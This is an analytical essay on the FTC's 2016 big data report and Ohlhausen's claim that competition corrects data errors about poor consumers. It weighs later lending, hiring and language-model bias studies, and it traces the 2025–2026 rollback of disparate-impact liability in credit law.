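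In her *PrivacyCon 2018 Opening Remarks* (2018), Ohlhausen said the workshop on privacy and data security had made clear that people can suffer injuries other than financial loss, such as stalking or medical identity theft. The experts had disagreed widely about what else counts as an injury, and she said that measuring injuries was difficult and needed more research. She reported no findings from the workshop on how often companies misjudge poor applicants or how often a rival then accepts them.

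## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

### Were the harms hypothetical in 2016?

Two policy groups that liked Ohlhausen's statement thought the FTC had described harms it could not demonstrate. In TechFreedom's press release, Berin Szoka complained that the report was full of "mights", "concerns" and "worries" but had few concrete examples. He said this was unsurprising because no economist had taken part in the workshop. The press release also wrongly quoted Ohlhausen as saying that the report gave "undue credence to hypothetical harms". Those words come from a sentence that begins with "if" and warns policymakers in general.

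Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, was friendlier. His statement, ITIF's *The FTC Understands How Big Data Helps Empower Consumers*, praised the Commission for drawing attention to benefits. He thought it had found tangible examples of people gaining from big data but "could only speculate about how consumers might be harmed". Ohlhausen had cited Castro's workshop remarks about the business opportunity in scoring low-income people more accurately. She wrote that competition "may well" resolve companies' misunderstandings, but he went further, writing that market forces "will provide corrective action" and that government need not intervene.

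The charge of speculation is partly right. CompuCredit and LeapLab were real companies whose conduct caused people to lose credit or money, but neither case shows how often a predictive model wrongly excludes someone. Castro asked for less evidence of the benefits, though the Commission also had no figures for how many people RiskView helped.

Szoka's complaint about missing economics is weaker, because the economics is in the footnotes. One footnote cites research showing that charging customers different prices can help or hurt consumers, depending on how sellers do it, and can make competition more or less intense. Szoka plausibly argued that charging poorer online shoppers more would be a bad strategy because they can easily compare prices, but theory alone does not settle the question.

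Another footnote in the FTC report describes two studies of discrimination. In a randomised experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés under different names, and the résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. Scott Morton and colleagues found that African-American and Latino buyers paid about 2% more for cars offline but similar prices online, apparently because online buyers were anonymous. These harms are well measured, but human sellers and employers caused them. The car study also fits poorly with Ohlhausen's side, because the buyers did better when the seller knew less about them, while Cooper's case for sorting depends on companies knowing more.

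So most of the feared prediction errors were still hypothetical, in Ohlhausen's sense, in 2016. That describes the evidence at the time and does not mean the errors were rare.

### Does competition correct errors about disadvantaged people?

There was already one reason to doubt that market incentives are enough to keep data accurate. *The Federal Trade Commission's Inner Privacy Struggle* (Hoofnagle, 2018) cites an FTC study, required by Congress, that found material errors in 13% of consumers' credit files, even though lenders pay credit bureaus for accurate ones. An error does not always change a lender's decision, so 13% is not the share of people wrongly refused credit.

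Later research tested parts of Ohlhausen's argument more directly. The most favourable result comes from *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022). The paper examined a large online lending platform that used data beyond the usual credit file, and compared its decisions with those a traditional model would have made about the same applicants. The traditional model would have been 70% more likely to reject them and would have charged higher interest to the people it approved. The applicants who benefited most from the platform's approach had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default. Lending to them also raised the platform's returns.

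This is close to what Ohlhausen predicted, since a company with better analysis found good borrowers whom conventional scoring undervalued and made money from them. The evidence is limited because the comparison was with a model's hypothetical decisions. The researchers did not check whether people rejected by one lender were accepted by another, and the results come from a single platform.

In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) help explain why such borrowers existed. They showed that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income people, mainly because these people's credit files contained too little information. A better formula applied to the same files would not have helped much. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half the gap in approval rates between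 disadvantaged groups and others.

That supports Ohlhausen's view that more data could help the poor. It gives less reason to expect help from rivals with "a better algorithm", since even a clever algorithm can do little with an almost empty file. The problem may also sustain itself, because people whom lenders keep refusing never build the record that would show they repay.

Better prediction may also help some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on nearly ten million US mortgages to compare a traditional statistical model of default with a machine-learning model, which can find more complicated patterns. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning model. When the researchers simulated a competitive market, that model slightly increased the number of people who got loans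 but widened the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. This suggests that the gains from better prediction are not automatic, but one study of race and mortgages does not refute Ohlhausen's claim, which was about low-income households and "many" uses of big data.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues came closest to testing competition itself in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022). They studied mortgages for which government-backed companies or agencies bear the risk of default. A set formula determines the charge for that risk, so two borrowers with the same charge should cost the lender about the same. Yet Black and Latino borrowers paid more than comparable white borrowers, over $450 million a year more in total.

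Any rival could have offered these borrowers a slightly lower rate and still made a profit, and some apparently did. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, online lenders had smaller gaps than other lenders from 2009 to 2015. On loans backed by the government-sponsored companies, their gaps were no smaller in those years but were smaller by 2018 and 2019. Competition and automation may therefore have reduced the overcharging, but slowly, and lenders in this market hardly needed to predict default.

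Evidence on hiring is similarly mixed. The FTC reported in 2016 that Xerox, while developing a new test for applicants, found that experience in a similar job, which it had long favoured, was unrelated to productivity or how long people stayed. Xerox corrected its own mistake because more accurate hiring was profitable. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI system. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and those hired were more likely to stay for at least a month. Better information seems to have produced better matches, although the experiment was not about people whom employers had previously shut out.

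*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, scored about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models tended to score women higher, and Black men lower, than equally qualified white men. The researchers estimated that this could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and no employer acted on the scores. But if many employers bought the same model, such a bias would be hard for competition to correct, because a candidate would face the same mistake at each one.

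The evidence for Ohlhausen's mechanism is stronger than it was in 2016, at least where a lender obtains new data. There is still little evidence that competition works quickly or reaches most of the people whom companies misjudge.

### Accurate predictions that fall harder on one group

Ohlhausen's argument is about error. It has much less force when a prediction is accurate and still puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

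Suppose a lender knows only its applicants' zip codes. As in the earlier invented example, it makes $150 on each loan that is repaid and loses $700 on each default. In one area, 10 of every 100 applicants would default, and the lender would make $6,500 by accepting all 100. In another, 20 of every 100 would default, and it would lose $2,000. So it refuses everyone in the second area, although 80 of the 100 would have repaid. If most residents there are Black, the rule mainly excludes Black applicants.

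The lender is right about the average. A rival with the same data would also lose money in the second area, so a lender that ignored the difference would be at a competitive disadvantage. A rival with better data about individuals could serve some of the 80, and Ohlhausen's argument would apply again in that case. But if the best available data still leave a gap between the groups, market pressure will tend to preserve that gap.

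In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the FTC had found that scores based on people's credit histories predicted car insurance claims. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African-American customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by about 4%. Only a small part of this increase arose because the scores stood in for race, since they also predicted claims among people of the same race. Dropping the scores would have lowered the average price Black customers paid, but it would also have made a company's predictions less accurate.

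Economists can separate these two effects. Suppose a model predicts risk as

risk = a + b × (zip code measure) + c × (group)

where c is the part of risk associated with group membership. If the company leaves group out when it builds the model, b changes, because zip code partly reveals a person's group and so picks up some of c. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, which the FTC cited, proposed including group when estimating the model and then giving everyone the same average value for it when making predictions. Zip code then counts only for what it predicts among people of the same group.

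This stops other data from standing in for race, with some loss of accuracy. It does not remove gaps caused by real differences in zip code, income or past repayment. It also requires the company to know people's race, and the FTC acknowledged that companies correcting for old prejudices might need to collect demographic information they would not otherwise have.

Some commenters had told the Commission that unequal effects are inherent in any statistical analysis and are nothing new. They were right, but a lender can't determine from that which effects are acceptable. Economists can estimate the losses from a fairer rule, and someone then has to decide whether to accept them.

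### Disparate impact in credit law in December 2026

In 2016 the law partly addressed this problem, because the lender in the zip code example would have had to defend its rule against a disparate-impact claim. The federal government has since rejected that approach. In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it US policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B that November, and they have been in force since July 2026.

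The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains the Bureau's reasoning. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the Bureau found no similar reference to effects. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original rules, had relied on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its motives.

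Opponents replied that "on the basis of" can cover effects, and that a provision on punitive damages implies that some violations are unintentional. They also noted that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals has held that the statute allows disparate-impact claims. Two other federal appeals courts have assumed that it does without deciding, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Part of the policy argument closely resembles Ohlhausen's. One industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to drop policies that get in the way. As the zip code example shows, this incentive covers only borrowers whom a lender can identify as creditworthy. In her 2016 statement, Ohlhausen did not ask for the change.

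Each side also accused the other of relying on hypothetical harms. The Bureau worried that lenders might consider race to avoid liability, but opponents pointed out that it had given no example of a lender doing so. An anonymous supporter of the rule said there was no clear evidence that disparate-impact liability had improved access to credit. Critics answered that intent is hard to prove, especially when an AI model makes the decision.

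The new rule leaves much of the old law in place. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of race, and supporters of the rule agreed that this includes deliberately using zip code as a substitute for race. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, and some state laws allow them over lending more generally. The change therefore matters most for car loans, credit cards, small business loans and other credit besides home loans, in states without such laws.

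It may not last, either. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, is helping to represent them. Law360 reports that this is the second such case, in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

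Some states also disagree with Washington. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule has been in force since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to stop it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

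### Who should have to prove what

Disparate impact is partly a rule about the burden of proof, since it makes the lender justify an unequal effect. Without this rule, someone who suspects discrimination has to prove that the lender intended to discriminate.

Ohlhausen would generally put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a use of data, because restrictions also hurt people. If regulators discourage a new credit score because of a harm that never happens, the people the score would have helped go without loans, and nobody can identify them. Szoka cited the FTC's warning to companies not to sell analytics to customers they had "reason to know" would discriminate. He thought this standard was vague enough to deter more flexible credit scoring.

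Ramirez does not appear to have replied publicly to Ohlhausen's statement, but in her Aspen speech she had put the burden on companies to check their own algorithms. Companies have the data and the models. If a person they turn down must prove harm before anyone examines the algorithms, the harm may stay hypothetical for lack of an examination.

Who judges the proof also matters. Szoka wanted the FTC's Bureau of Economics to be more involved. Hoofnagle reports that the agency already assigns one of the bureau's economists to every privacy and security matter, and that these economists tend to regard the injuries in such cases as speculative. He found that a reading list apparently used by the bureau left out economic research on the costs of weak privacy to consumers. He thinks calls for giving the economists a larger role usually come from people who want less privacy enforcement, though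 he concedes that the calls have some merit.

One of his examples is from the 1980s, when some lenders' contracts let them seize a borrower's household goods. Wendy Gramm, then the bureau's director, reasoned that borrowers who disliked these terms could perhaps shop elsewhere, and that without such terms some might get no credit at all. Both points are sensible economic reasoning, but they don't show that another lender was offering better terms.

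On prediction errors, Ramirez has the better argument about who should collect the evidence, because outsiders cannot collect it. Even the lender does not know how many good borrowers it refuses, since it never sees them repay. It could estimate the number by lending to a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. In the earlier invented example, the 320 rejected applicants would have cost the lender $88,000, or $275 each on average. Lending to 32 of them at random would cost about $8,800 of its $68,000 profit. A sample that small would give only a rough estimate, and a lender might reasonably object to the cost, but the trial would be the sort of empirical test Ohlhausen asked for.
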